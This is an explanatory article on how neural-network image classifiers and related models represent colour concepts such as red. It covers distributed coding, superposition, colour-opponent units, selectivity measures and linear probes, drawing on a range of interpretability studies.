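# How neural networks represent colour concepts such as red, and how far those concepts depend on other features

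## What would it mean for a network to store red?

An image classifier is a computer program that names the main object in a photograph, such as a strawberry, a fire engine or a tabby cat. Modern classifiers are neural networks, programs that learn the task from examples instead of following hand-written rules. They respond to colour as well as to shape and texture, and researchers can often tell from a network's internal activity whether the object was red. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what the numbers inside a neural network represent, investigate what form that information takes. They take much of their vocabulary from older arguments in neuroscience and psychology about how a brain might represent things.

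### From three numbers to a vector

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels, and each pixel consists of three numbers, the amounts of red, green and blue light at that spot. On a scale from 0 to 1, pure red is (1, 0, 0) and white is (1, 1, 1). Both have the same first number, so even before a network processes the image, whether a pixel is red depends on how its first number compares with the other two.

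A network processes these numbers through units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and outputs the total, which is called its activation. In most image classifiers, it also replaces a negative total with zero, an operation called ReLU. For example, a unit that receives one pixel and has the weights 1, −0.5 and −0.5 outputs 1 for pure red and 0 for white. Green gives −0.5, which becomes 0. But the unit responds more strongly to orange (1, 0.5, 0), which gives 0.75, than to a dark red (0.5, 0, 0), which gives 0.5. A single activation mixes hue and brightness, and separating them takes at least one more unit with different weights.

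Each unit in the first layer of a real classifier receives a small patch of pixels, and its weights can vary across the patch. A unit may therefore respond most to a coloured edge, such as red on the left and green on the right. Each later layer takes the activations of the layer before it as input, up to a last layer with one unit for each object name. The classifier's answer is the name whose unit has the highest activation.

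A network's weights start out random, and an algorithm adjusts them during training. For each photograph in a large labelled collection, the algorithm compares the network's output with the label and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. *Joint representation of color and form in convolutional neural networks* (Taylor and Xu, 2021) examined five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection whose labels name objects. Nothing in this training requires the network to identify colours, so any information about red in a trained classifier is there because it helped the network name objects or because training never removed it.

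Instead of three numbers, a layer with *d* units produces *d* activations for each picture. We can treat this list as a vector, a point in a space of *d* dimensions, which is the layer's representation of the picture. Bau (2024) points out in *Geometry of Distributed Representations* that in a network that runs strictly from one layer to the next, each layer is a bottleneck that determines everything after it. If the colour of a strawberry affects the final answer, it must therefore affect the vector in every layer on the way, so those vectors must contain red in some form.

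The simplest way for a network to store red would be to give it a unit of its own. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an ideal classifier in which each unit would fire for only one visual feature, such as the colour red, a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. Some units in real networks come close to this, but many do not. A feature here is a property of the input that the activations track, a definition that Elhage and colleagues would readily agree is loose.

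"Toy Models of Superposition" considers three definitions of a feature: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, or any property to which a large enough network would reliably give its own unit. It tentatively favours the last.

A network stores red only in the sense that its weights persist and re-create the pattern of activity for red when a suitable input arrives. While no red thing is in view, that pattern is not present anywhere in the network. *Distributed Representations*, a 1986 chapter by Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart to which much of this literature goes back, makes the same point about memory in general.

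### Sixteen coloured shapes

In 1989 the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe used a small example to set out the main ways a network could encode objects, and *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) adapts it to artificial networks. In the example, objects come in four colours (red, green, blue, yellow) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle, star), which makes sixteen objects, and each unit is either on or off. The codes differ in how many units they need and in what a unit in the next layer can compute from them.

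The most literal code has sixteen units, one for each combination of colour and shape, such as red circle or red square. It is extremely flexible, though it looks wasteful. Each object has its own weight into the next layer, so a unit there can respond to any selection of objects. The code can also represent a red circle and a blue square together without confusing them. But it has no single unit for red, only four separate units for the red objects. A weighted sum of the four would identify red without error, but the units have nothing in common. Adjusting a weight for red circles during training therefore does nothing for red stars.

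Giving each colour and each shape its own unit reduces the number of units from sixteen to eight. A red circle now turns on "red" and "circle". Red has its own unit, and new combinations need no extra units, since a network that had never been shown a yellow star would already have units for "yellow" and "star". But the network loses selectivity. Suppose a unit in the next layer should respond to red circles and green triangles, but not to red triangles or green circles. Call the weights from the red, green, circle and triangle units *R*, *G*, *C* and *T*. The wanted objects produce the totals *R* + *C* and *G* + *T*, and the unwanted ones produce *R* + *T* and *G* + *C*. Both pairs add up to *R* + *G* + *C* + *T*, so the wanted totals cannot both be above a threshold while the unwanted totals are both below it. Hinton and colleagues gave this argument for points on a plane, with two coordinates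 in place of colour and shape. Solving the problem does not necessarily require returning to sixteen units. In a similar puzzle about three-letter words, they added units for only the two letter pairs that mattered.

Four units are the minimum, because four on/off units have exactly sixteen patterns. But if the patterns are assigned to objects arbitrarily, red can become unreadable for the next layer. Suppose the red circle is 1100, the red square 0011, the green circle 1010 and the green square 0101. The two red patterns add up to 1111, and so do the two green ones, so the arithmetic of the last paragraph applies again and no choice of weights separates red from green. Several further layers could recover the colour, but no single unit in the next layer can respond to red. Olah adds that such a code generally cannot represent anything in between, such as a purple square with rounded corners.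 Using two units for colour and two for shape would make red readable again, so the problem comes partly from assigning patterns without regard to colour, not just from having so few units.

### Many units per concept, many concepts per unit

Hinton and his co-authors call a code local when each thing has its own unit. In a distributed representation, each thing corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in the patterns for many things. Hinton's *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding* summarises this as a many-to-many relation between concepts and neurons, and compares the word "distributed" to the word "moving", presumably because both need a frame of reference. In the eight-unit code, for example, a red circle is a pattern over two units, each of which also serves three other objects, but red is a single unit. The code is therefore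 distributed with respect to objects but local with respect to colours. Spratling (2005), in *Local versus distributed*, complained that the two terms invite misreading and describe neural codes poorly. The complaint is understandable, since calling a network's code distributed explains little about how it represents red unless one also specifies what the code distributes.

Hinton and colleagues use coarse coding to explain why units that respond to many things can be useful. Each unit covers a broad zone, the zones overlap, and the exact value lies where the active zones intersect. Hinton's lecture has a small example with three overlapping grids, which works well for colours. A flat chart with hue along one side and saturation (how far a colour is from grey) up the other can be divided into 30 × 30 small squares. One unit per square takes 900 units. If each unit instead covers a block of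 3 × 3 squares, a grid of blocks takes only 100 units, but it locates a colour only roughly. With two more grids laid over the first, each shifted one square across and one square up from the last, every colour activates three units, one in each grid, and only one small square lies inside all three blocks. This gives the accuracy of the 900 units with about 300, plus a few dozen extra along the edges. The three active units represent a particular shade of red only in combination.

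The benefit of broad zones depends on how many dimensions the code covers. For *n* units with zones of radius *r* in a space of *k* dimensions, accuracy is proportional to *n r*^(*k*−1). If the code covers only hue (*k* = 1), broadening the zones does not improve accuracy. For a colour with three independent numbers, like those of the pixel (*k* = 3), doubling the radius makes the same units four times as accurate.

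Coarse coding fails when many values fall in the same region at once, because the active zones are then consistent with too many combinations of values. Neighbouring colours also share units, so the next layer will tend to respond to orange as it does to red. This helps when the two colours call for similar responses, because what a network learns about one colour spreads to its neighbours without further training, but it is a problem when a small difference in colour should make a large difference to the answer.

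Spreading a concept across many units also changes what happens when one unit fails. Hinton and his co-authors trained a small network to link 20 written words to 20 arbitrary meanings through 20 intermediate units. Each word involved many of those units, and each unit was involved in many words. The trained network was 99.9% correct, and removing one intermediate unit typically made it slightly less reliable on several words. A network with one unit per word would have lost a single word completely. If red is spread in this way, deleting any one unit should make a classifier a little worse at several colours and at other things.

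### Composition and superposition

Olah argues that the term "distributed" has been used for two different strategies. Composition means describing an object by several independent features, each with its own meaning, as the eight-unit code does with colour and shape. Superposition means fitting more features into a layer than it has dimensions, so that the features have to share dimensions. His extreme case is the four-unit code, which represents sixteen unrelated items with four units.

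The two strategies compete for the same patterns. Four on/off units have sixteen patterns. If each unit stands for a feature that can be present or absent independently of the rest, all sixteen patterns are already in use for combinations of just four features. If the units are to hold sixteen separate items, no pattern is left over to show two of them together. Mixtures are possible when most combinations never occur, and colours are a convenient case, since an evenly coloured object has only one of them at a time. Thorpe had a code of this kind too, in which units A and B together mean green and D and E together mean square. One way to fill in its colour half is the following:

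| Colour | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yellow | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three units now encode four colours, and three more can encode the shapes in the same way. No single unit represents red. A is on for green and blue, B for red and green, and C for red and blue. But B + C − A is 2 for red and 0 for every other colour, whatever the shape, so the next layer can easily detect red.

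When activations are graded, the way features share units can be described geometrically. In what Elhage and colleagues call a linear representation, each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and the layer's vector is the sum of the directions for the features present, each multiplied by how strongly it is present. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) applies this to the three colour values of a pixel, represented by only two units. Red, green and blue point at equal angles to one another, along (1, 0), (−1/2, √3/2) and (−1/2, −√3/2). Some colours then share a point. A dark red with the values (1/3, 0, 0) lands on (1/3, 0), and so does a salmon pink with the values (1, 2/3, 2/3), because its green and blue cancel two thirds of its red. White lands on the same point as black. If at most two of the three primaries may be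 present at once, every remaining colour has its own point, but this rules out salmon and white, which contain all three. This is a small example of superposition, in which a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, on the condition that they are rarely all present together.

A unit can respond to several features without those features being in superposition. Suppose red lies along one unit and squareness along another, and both directions are then rotated by 45 degrees. Each unit now responds to both features, but the directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other, and the next layer's weights can reverse the rotation. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, therefore use a definition that ignores individual units. They count features as being in superposition when their directions overlap and a single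 decoder can still recover each feature to within a set error.

*Do VLMs Have Bad Eyes?* (2025) describes a unit in a vision-language model, a network that handles pictures and text together, that activates highly for circles, squares, pink and red, and presents this as strong evidence of superposition. It is good evidence that these features share a unit, but it doesn't show that the network has more features to represent than dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability work, still treats superposition in large language models as a hypothesis and notes that shared units can arise even when there are enough units for each feature to have its own. For colour in image classifiers, it is safer to say that many units help represent red, because that claim doesn't depend on whether the network uses superposition.

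### Three things "red is a relation" can mean

People who say a network stores red as a relation, rather than as something in a particular place, may mean any of three things.

One claim is that red is spread over many units, each of which also serves other concepts. This concerns how concepts map onto units, while the relation in question is between activations, as in B + C − A.

Another view is that red is defined by its similarities to other colours. A pattern represents red because it is close to orange and far from green, whatever its particular activations are. Rotating the whole space would change the activations but preserve all the distances, so the pattern would still represent red. The weak form of this claim is that a layer places red near similar colours such as orange. The strong form is that these distances are enough to identify red, which may be false even if the weak form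 is true.

The last is that red depends on the object. Write *v*(*c*, *o*) for the representation of object *o* in colour *c*. If colour and object are independent, this is the sum of a part for the object and a part for the colour, *v*(*c*, *o*) = *a*(*o*) + *b*(*c*), and repainting a green object red changes the vector by *b*(red) − *b*(green) whether the object is a car or a cup. If the coding is interactive, the change differs between the car and the cup. To test this, Taylor and Xu compare the "colour spaces" of different objects. An object's colour space is the table of similarities among a layer's representations of that object in a range of colours, twelve in their main experiments. The more the tables agree across objects, the more independent they consider the coding to be.

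Thorpe's codes, with one small change, show that each claim can be true while the other two are false. In the code with A, B and C, red is spread over shared units, but its pattern is the same for every shape, and it is no closer to one colour than to another because any two colours differ in exactly two units. The change is to replace the four colour units in the eight-unit code with a single graded unit, whose activation is 1 for red, 0.8 for orange and 0.5 for yellow. Red then has a position among its neighbours, and an activation of 1 can't be interpreted without knowing where orange and yellow fall, but the colour occupies only one unit and is unaffected by shape.

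The remaining case is the code with sixteen units, in which each object has its own unit. No object is spread across several units, and all sixteen patterns are equally far apart, so their similarity carries no information. The representation of colour depends entirely on the object, because going from green to red switches one pair of units for circles and a different pair for triangles. Comparing colour spaces would not reveal this dependence, because every two colours are equally far apart within both circles and triangles, and so the tables of distances match. Matching distances therefore do not show that the objects share a red, although differing distances do rule out a colour part that simply adds on.

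## Which units in an image classifier respond to colour?

Researchers can check whether a network represents red across many units by recording each unit's response as they change the colours in a picture. Most of the detailed recordings were made between 2017 and 2021 on convolutional networks, the standard image classifiers of the 2010s. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position in the picture, and these studies generally count all the copies of a filter as one unit.

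### A filter that compares red with green

Suppose a filter covers one pixel and has a weight of +1 on red, −1 on green and 0 on blue. The red pixel (0.8, 0.2, 0.2) gives a total of 0.6. Any grey gives 0, because its red and green amounts are equal, and the green pixel (0.2, 0.8, 0.2) gives −0.6. This is called colour opponency, meaning that some colours raise the unit's output and others lower it. The total alone doesn't separate hue from brightness, since a dimmer red (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) and an orange (0.8, 0.5, 0.1) both give 0.3.

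A second filter can separate the dim red from the orange. It compares yellow with blue, using weights of 0.5 on red, 0.5 on green and −1 on blue, and gives 0.3 for the bright red, 0.15 for the dim red and 0.55 for the orange. If a unit in the next layer subtracts this output from the first filter's output, it gets 0.3 for the bright red, 0.15 for the dim red and −0.25 for the orange. Magenta would also give a positive result, so ruling it out takes another comparison.

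ReLU turns the −0.6 for green into 0, so the filter's output for green is the same as for grey. Harris, Mihai and Hare (2020), in *How Convolutional Neural Network Architecture Biases Learned Opponency and Colour Tuning*, therefore use a stricter test from neuroscience. They take a unit's activation for a black picture as its baseline and call the unit colour-opponent only if some hues raise its activation above the baseline and others lower it below. After ReLU this requires a baseline above zero, which is possible because units usually add a constant, called a bias, to their totals. With a bias of 0.2, the red–green filter gives 0.2 for black, 0.8 for the bright red and 0 for green, so it passes.

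Filters that cover several pixels can also be opponent in space. If a filter has the red–green weights on its left pixel and the same weights with their signs reversed on its right pixel, a plain red surface gives 0.6 − 0.6 = 0, while red on the left and green on the right gives 1.2. Physiologists call cells that behave like this double-opponent. Such a unit is highly sensitive to colour, but an experimenter who showed it only plain coloured cards would conclude that it does not respond to colour.

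### Measuring colour selectivity

The colour selectivity index measures how much a unit's activation depends on colour. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, computed it for VGG-M, a classifier with five convolutional layers. For each unit, they averaged up to 100 of the image patches that activated it most, giving more weight to patches with higher activations. They found the main direction in which the colours of this average picture vary, and measured the angle between that direction and the line from black through grey to white. The index is this angle divided by 90 degrees, so it is 0 for a picture that varies only in brightness and 1 for one that varies only in colour.

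There is also a more direct version, which Sanchez-Cesteros, Rincon and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Skip Connection for Enhanced Color Selectivity in CNN Architectures*, write as

index = 1 − (total activation for the patches in greyscale) / (total activation for the same patches in colour).

If a unit's best patches produce a total of 50 in colour and 20 in greyscale, its index is 0.6.

The two versions can give very different results. A unit that responds to the shape of a strawberry will have a red average picture and a large angle because strawberries are red, even if a grey strawberry activates it just as much. In *On the Color Vision of Deep Neural Networks*, Flachot (2022) objects more generally that colour biases in the photographs can affect the index. Conversely, a unit that responds to any vivid colour will have a greyish average picture and a small angle, even though removing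 the colour would silence it. The greyscale version is the better test because it changes the colour and measures the effect on the unit, though neither version identifies which colour matters.

Using the angle, Rafegas and colleagues classed about 40% of units in VGG-M's first layer as colour-selective, 30% in the second and around 20% in the deeper layers. They describe deeper units as tending to become indifferent to colour. But the layers also grow, from 96 units to 256 and then 512, so the number of colour-selective units rises from roughly 38 in the first layer to 77 in the second and 100 in each of the others. The network does rely on colour, because its error rate on a set of ImageNet photographs rose from 27.5% to 51.1% when they were in greyscale.

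Many of the deeper units respond to colour and form together. One "red-mushroom" unit in the fourth layer responds most strongly to image patches of red mushrooms. A high activation is evidence of a particular object part in a particular colour, so it would be a poor guide to whether a car is red. In *Color Representation in CNNs*, Rafegas and Vanrell (2017) describe the same progression more generally, from early units that represent regions of a single colour or edges between opposed colours to deep units that respond to combinations such as a car wheel, a face or an object surrounded by blue sky. Taylor and Xu later looked for this mixing of colour and form in whole layers.

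### A much lower count

Engilberge, Collins and Süsstrunk (2017), in *Color Representation in Deep Neural Networks*, found far smaller proportions of colour-sensitive units. They studied VGG-19, a deeper relative of VGG-M, and the older AlexNet, using about 3,000 photographs from one collection and 15,000 from another, each in colour and in greyscale. They measured a unit's colour sensitivity as its average activation for the colour photographs minus its average for the greyscale ones. A unit counted as colour-sensitive if the size of this difference, whether positive or negative, was more than twice the standard deviation of the differences in its layer. In VGG-19, about 7.1% of units met this criterion, with little variation between layers.

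The threshold by itself largely determines that figure. In a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero, about 5% of values lie more than two standard deviations from zero, however wide the distribution is. If every unit in a layer became ten times as sensitive to colour, the threshold would rise tenfold too and the count wouldn't change. Averaging over all photographs also hides some opponent units. If red photographs raise a unit's activation by 0.6 and an equal number of green ones lower it by 0.6, its measured sensitivity is zero.

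Engilberge and colleagues fed the network 100 plain pictures, each a single fully saturated hue, and plotted the activation of each colour-sensitive unit against hue. Most curves had one or two peaks. One unit near the end of the network peaked at both red and green, and another responded to almost every hue except one. A few units did not respond to any plain picture, presumably because they needed some shape or texture as well.

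They also found a unit in AlexNet's fourth layer that responded primarily to red and showed little preference among object classes, which makes it about the closest to a "red unit" in these recordings. By contrast, the pictures that most strongly activated one unit in VGG-19's last convolutional layer all showed yellow buses. Engilberge and colleagues scored class preference from 0, for a unit equally active across all classes, to 1, for a unit active for a single class. The yellow-bus unit scored only 0.22, against roughly 0.12 for most of the others they examined, so judging a unit by its few top pictures makes it look much more specialised than it is.

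### Recolouring what a unit prefers

For *Processing of chromatic information in a deep convolutional neural network* (2018), Alban Flachot and Karl Gegenfurtner trained 34 copies of AlexNet and examined the 96 first-layer units in each, along with those in the published network. About half of the units responded mostly to colour and half mostly to brightness. The colour units clustered around two perpendicular axes in colour space, so the first layer does make comparisons of the general kind shown above, but the clusters are broad and the axes are visible only when all 35 networks are pooled. AlexNet's early layers also form two separate streams, a leftover from training on two processors. In 32 of the 35 networks, colour and brightness units were divided between the streams more sharply than expected by chance.

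For the deeper layers they used coloured discs on a grey background. The 2018 abstract reports that units in higher layers respond less to colour on average, while Flachot, summarising the same study in his thesis, reports a remarkable increase in the last convolutional layer's response to coloured stimuli relative to grey ones. Both can be true, because late units hardly responded to discs. If a typical unit responded at 10 to coloured discs and 8 to grey ones in an early layer, but at 2 and 0.5 in a late layer, its response to coloured discs would have fallen by four fifths while the ratio of coloured to grey rose from 1.25 to 4.

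In *Color for object recognition*, Flachot and Gegenfurtner (2021) replaced the discs from their earlier study with image patches. They searched the 1.2 million ImageNet training pictures for the patch that activated each unit most, divided it into segments by colour, and changed the hue and colourfulness of one segment at a time. They kept the pattern of light and dark the same, so the shape that activated the unit stayed constant while only the colour varied. Colour sensitivity was high in the last convolutional layer of all three networks they tested, AlexNet, VGG-16 and VGG-19.

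Double-opponent units appeared in large numbers in AlexNet's first layer and the fourth layer of the VGG networks, where units cover areas about ten pixels across. In later layers, some units preferred up to three different hues, each in a different part of the image patch. Early units preferred a wide range of hues, whereas the preferences of late units mostly fell along a single axis from blue to orange. If few late units respond most strongly to red, red has to be recovered largely from units that respond more strongly to something else, such as orange.

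Units tended to respond less to a segment in a hue they didn't prefer than to the same segment in grey, just as the red–green filter gives a lower output for green than for grey. The effect carried over to the classifiers' accuracy, which was lowest when the hue was about 90 degrees from the original on the colour circle, and was then lower than for greyscale versions of the same pictures.

### How architecture changes opponency

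Harris and colleagues asked whether the shape of a network affects how it learns to represent colour. They used a small classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and narrowed its second layer to between 1 and 32 units, creating a bottleneck that all input to the later layers must pass through. They also varied the number of convolutional layers after the bottleneck from none to four. They trained ten copies of each combination and repeated the experiment under different conditions, for a total of 2,490 networks.

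With a narrow bottleneck, nearly all of the bottleneck's units became colour-opponent, and most of those were also spatially opponent. Most units in the following layer were not opponent. With a wide bottleneck, opponent units were spread more evenly across the layers. Units in narrow bottlenecks mostly compared the pixel's own red, green and blue values, with green against magenta as the main axis. Wide bottlenecks, especially in shallow networks, also had units tuned to particular hues such as orange-red. Harris and colleagues suspect that a narrow bottleneck forces the network to find an efficient code for colour, which seems right, since each pixel has three colour values and the bottleneck can pass on only one or two numbers.

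In control experiments, shuffling the three colour channels at random for each picture removed most colour opponency but left spatial opponency, so units become colour-opponent only if colours are consistent across pictures. Rotating all hues by 90 degrees moved the peak at orange-red by exactly 90 degrees, to green, so this preference must come from the photographs. The most common preferences stayed at the extremes of the red, green and blue channels, which suggests that they come from the input format. Networks trained to read house numbers, for which colour hardly matters, had fewer colour-opponent units.

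Another control is less convincing. Networks with random starting weights had no opponent units, which Harris and colleagues take as evidence that training produces opponency. But if the biases also started at zero, as they often do, every unit's baseline response to a black picture would be zero. Activations cannot fall below zero after ReLU, so no unit could have passed the test, whatever its weights. A fairer comparison used random weights with the same mean and spread as a trained network's. Some opponent units appeared, but without the organisation by layer.

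It is unclear how far the result extends to larger classifiers. On ImageNet, opponency rose only for the narrowest bottlenecks, and the organisation was partial. These networks reached just 5% to 20% accuracy, so they are weak evidence of what a competent ImageNet classifier would learn.

### Do late layers become less sensitive to colour?

The four groups used different networks and different tests, and their results for the late layers don't line up:

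| Study | Networks | Test | Late convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engilberge and colleagues | VGG-19, AlexNet | Colour minus greyscale activation, averaged over all photographs | Lower average sensitivity, similar share of sensitive units |
| Rafegas and colleagues | VGG-M | Colours in the average of a unit's best patches | Share falls to about 20% |
| Flachot and Gegenfurtner | AlexNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 | Recolouring each unit's best patch | High sensitivity in the last layer |
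| Harris and colleagues | Small CIFAR-10 networks | Plain hues against a black baseline | Fewer opponent units in the last layer, more in the one before |

The threshold is the better explanation for why Engilberge and colleagues found so few colour-sensitive units. Flachot suggests another plausible one, that their photographs contained objects such as planes and sheep, which don't have a characteristic colour. His objection that their plain pictures contained no colour contrast applies to the hue curves but not to the 7.1%, which came from photographs. The fall in average sensitivity with depth doesn't depend on the threshold, but it uses raw activations, which can be larger in one layer than in another for reasons unrelated to colour.

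The fall that Rafegas and colleagues report may also come partly from their measure. Late units often respond to varied pictures, and averaging those pictures produces a blurry grey with a low index. Recolouring a single patch avoids this but may overstate the role of colour, because it tests a unit only around the picture that activates it most, where colour may matter more than usual. Most of the disagreement could therefore come from the measures, though proving this would take both tests on the same units of the same network. The figures from Harris and colleagues don't really conflict with the others, since a unit can be very sensitive to colour without being opponent. Harris and colleagues also warn that their test may not suit deep layers.

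Another way to test whether late colour-selective units matter is to remove them. Sanchez-Cesteros and colleagues divided the filters in the last block of three convolutional networks into four groups by colour-selectivity index and switched off one group at a time. Removing the more selective groups tended to reduce accuracy more. In a DenseNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a small version of ImageNet, removing the most selective group lowered accuracy by 16 percentage points. No intact network in the study scored above 29% on that dataset. But the largest loss among the three standard networks, 21 points, came from removing a VGG-16 group with an index between 0.25 and 0.5, and the standard ResNet never lost more than 2 points. In versions with an added connection that carries the first block's output straight to the last block, losses reached 26 points for the DenseNet and 12 for the ResNet.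 The distribution of the index depended much more on the training pictures than on the architecture.

### CLIP and vision transformers

CLIP, a 2021 model, was trained to match 400 million pictures with their captions, so unlike an ImageNet classifier, it could benefit from learning colour words. In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) examined a version whose image encoder is a convolutional network. It had slightly fewer colour-selective units than object classifiers usually do, perhaps because some had come to respond to written text instead. The hues that the colour-selective units preferred still closely matched the hues in ImageNet, with a correlation of 0.965.

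Arias and colleagues then recorded the units' responses to 495,000 pictures of colour names in mismatched colours, such as the word "green" in red letters on a blue background. Some units responded to one colour wherever it appeared, and others to one colour word in any colour. A smaller group responded to a colour whether it appeared in the letters, in the background or as a written word. A unit that responds to red in all three forms comes closer to a concept of red than anything in the older classifiers. Surprisingly, some of this group were in early layers, where each unit covers only a small part of the picture. Further tests could check whether those units respond to the word or just to fragments of its letters.

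Most newer image models are vision transformers, which cut a picture into patches. Each patch has a list of numbers, called the residual stream, that every layer adds to. What counts as a unit is less obvious in these models. *IRIS* (2026), which studies how they respond to the orientation of lines, tests several candidates, including single numbers in the residual stream and the units inside each layer that have their own nonlinearity. The choice affects any count of colour units, since rotating the residual stream would change how many of its numbers look colour-selective without changing what it represents. Some recent work avoids the problem by measuring whole layers or models, as *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) does for eleven transformers and *Do Vision Encoders Exhibit Human-like Color Thresholds?* (2026) does for 50 networks of various types.

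In *Enhancing color selectivity in foundation models for downstream color vision tasks*, Bianco (2025) counts individual colour-selective units in the final outputs of several networks. He coloured handwritten digits in ten evenly spaced hues and compared each unit's activation for the 1,000 digits that activated it most with its activation for the same digits in grey. A unit counted as colour-selective if its activation for the grey digits was less than a quarter of its activation for the coloured ones. On average, 26% of units were colour-selective in transformers trained with labels or hashtags, and 10% in DINOv2, a family of transformers trained without labels. In ResNet-18, a convolutional classifier, only 7 of 512 units were colour-selective.

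These percentages are hard to compare across networks because the ratio changes when a constant is added to all of a unit's activations. A fall from 1 to 0.2 counts as selective, but an equal fall from 6 to 5.2 doesn't. About half of the selective units in the label-trained transformers responded to two separate ranges of hue, usually on nearly opposite sides of the colour circle. Bianco calls this opponency, but it doesn't meet the definition used by Harris and colleagues, which requires one of the two colours to lower the activation below its baseline.

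The number of selective units is also a poor guide to how much colour information a network contains. ResNet-18 had only seven, yet a linear readout, a weighted sum of all 512 activations, picked the correct hue out of ten 85% of the time. On photographs of vehicles in 15 colours, the same network beat every version of DINOv2. Bianco then raised DINOv2's average on the vehicles from 45% to 59% without retraining it. He calls his method a colour selectivity boost, but his formula leaves the colour-selective activations unchanged and replaces the size of each non-selective one with its square root. These sizes are all below 1, so taking the root increases them, from 0.04 to 0.2, for example. The improvement therefore came from changing the activations of units that the index had classed as non-selective.

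## How is red read from units that respond to several features?

Bianco's result for ResNet-18 suggests that a weighted sum can recover colour even from a network with very few colour-selective units. Researchers call such a sum a linear readout, or a linear probe. For a layer with *n* units, it is

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*a*ₙ + *b*

where *a*₁ to *a*ₙ are the activations, *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights and *b* is the bias. A score above zero counts as "red". To find the weights, a researcher runs labelled pictures through the network, records the activations and adjusts the readout until its scores match the labels. The network itself stays as it was. A unit in the next layer computes the same kind of sum before ReLU, so if a linear readout can detect red, a single unit in the next layer could too.

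### A four-unit example

Suppose a layer has one unit for warm-coloured curved shapes, one for warm-coloured straight shapes, one for curved shapes of any colour and one for straight shapes of any colour. The last two columns give the scores of two readouts, both with a bias of −1.

| Picture | Warm, curved | Warm, straight | Curved | Straight | Weights (1, 1, 0, 0) | Weights (1, 0, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
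| Red tomato | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Red car | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Green apple | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Green car | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

The first unit stays at 0 for the red car and the second stays at 0 for the tomato, so neither detects red in general. Their sum detects red in every case, but it would probably also detect orange, because both units respond to warm colours.

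Someone who trained the readout in the last column only on tomatoes and apples would never notice that it misses the red car. The second and fourth units are always at 0 in those pictures. Training changes each weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so these two weights stay at 0 if they start there. If the pictures show only red tomatoes and green cars instead, a readout with weights (0, 0, 1, 0) and a bias of −0.5 also gets every picture right, but it detects curves and would classify a green apple as red.

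The example also shows that one readout can work for every object even when the coding is interactive. If we treat the tomato and the apple as the same shape, going from green to red changes the representation by (2, 0, 0, 0) for the fruit and by (0, 2, 0, 0) for the car. These changes affect different units, and the readout works for both only because it has a weight for each unit.

If red instead added (1, 1, 0, 0) to every object, a readout trained on tomatoes and apples would put equal weights on the first two units and detect the red car, even with no cars in its training pictures. The general claim in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) implies that a readout will work on new combinations of colour and object only if each colour adds its own fixed vector, at right angles to the vectors for shape. The paper considers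 only linear readouts, because a flexible enough readout could memorise every combination.

### From single units to weighted sums

In 2017 it was still common to look for concepts in single units. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) did this systematically in *Network Dissection*, using a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts. The labels included one of eleven colour names for every pixel. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%. The unit's score for a concept was the area that the marked places and the concept shared, divided by the area that at least one of them covered. If 100 pixels are marked, 80 are red and 30 are both, the score for red is 30/150, or 0.2. They called a unit a detector for a concept if its score for that concept was above 0.04.

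In AlexNet, most detectors in the first two layers were for colours and textures, while detectors for objects and their parts were more common in the last convolutional layer. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which is unsurprising because its input contained no colour. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), a longer version of the work, covers more architectures and reports that the number of interpretable units varies widely with the architecture and the training pictures.

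The method makes it harder for a unit to qualify as a detector of a colour than of most objects. Each unit marks only about 0.5% of all positions, so for a colour that fills 20% of the pixels, a perfect unit would score only 0.5/20, or 0.025. Eleven colour names share all the pixels, so the average colour fills about 9% and has a maximum score of about 0.055, barely above the cut-off. Bau and colleagues found that changing the cut-off didn't alter the ranking of networks, but it could well alter the number of colour detectors relative to object detectors.

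They also tested whether the directions of individual units matter. They took the 256 units in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise places, and applied a random rotation to their activations. The number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated layer contained the same information. Training therefore seems to line up some concepts with single units. But rotation can also create a detector. In the four-unit example, rotating the first two units by 45 degrees produces a red unit. Its activation is (2 + 0)/√2, about 1.4, for both the tomato and the red car, and 0 for the green objects.

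In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used the same collection of pictures but learned a weight for every unit in a layer. One task was to mark where a concept appeared in a picture, and another was to decide whether it appeared at all. For the second task, they averaged each unit's activation over the picture, applied the readout formula, and converted the score into a probability. Weighted combinations usually did better than the best single unit, and up to four times as well for some colours. Accuracy generally rose with depth for other kinds of concept, but not for colours.

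Fong and Vedaldi then varied how many of the 256 units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer the readout could use. For marking where a concept appears, accuracy peaked at 8 units for materials and object parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Part of this difference may come from the method, which would weaken the evidence that colour is spread unusually widely. For this task they still counted a unit as active only in its top 0.5% of positions, and the readout had no bias, so it could mark a place only if at least one unit was active there. Sixteen units can therefore cover at most 8% of all positions, and a colour that fills 9% of the pixels needs at least 18 units to cover its area, however specialised they are. Saying whether a concept is present involved no such rule, and most kinds of concept needed about 50 units for that task.

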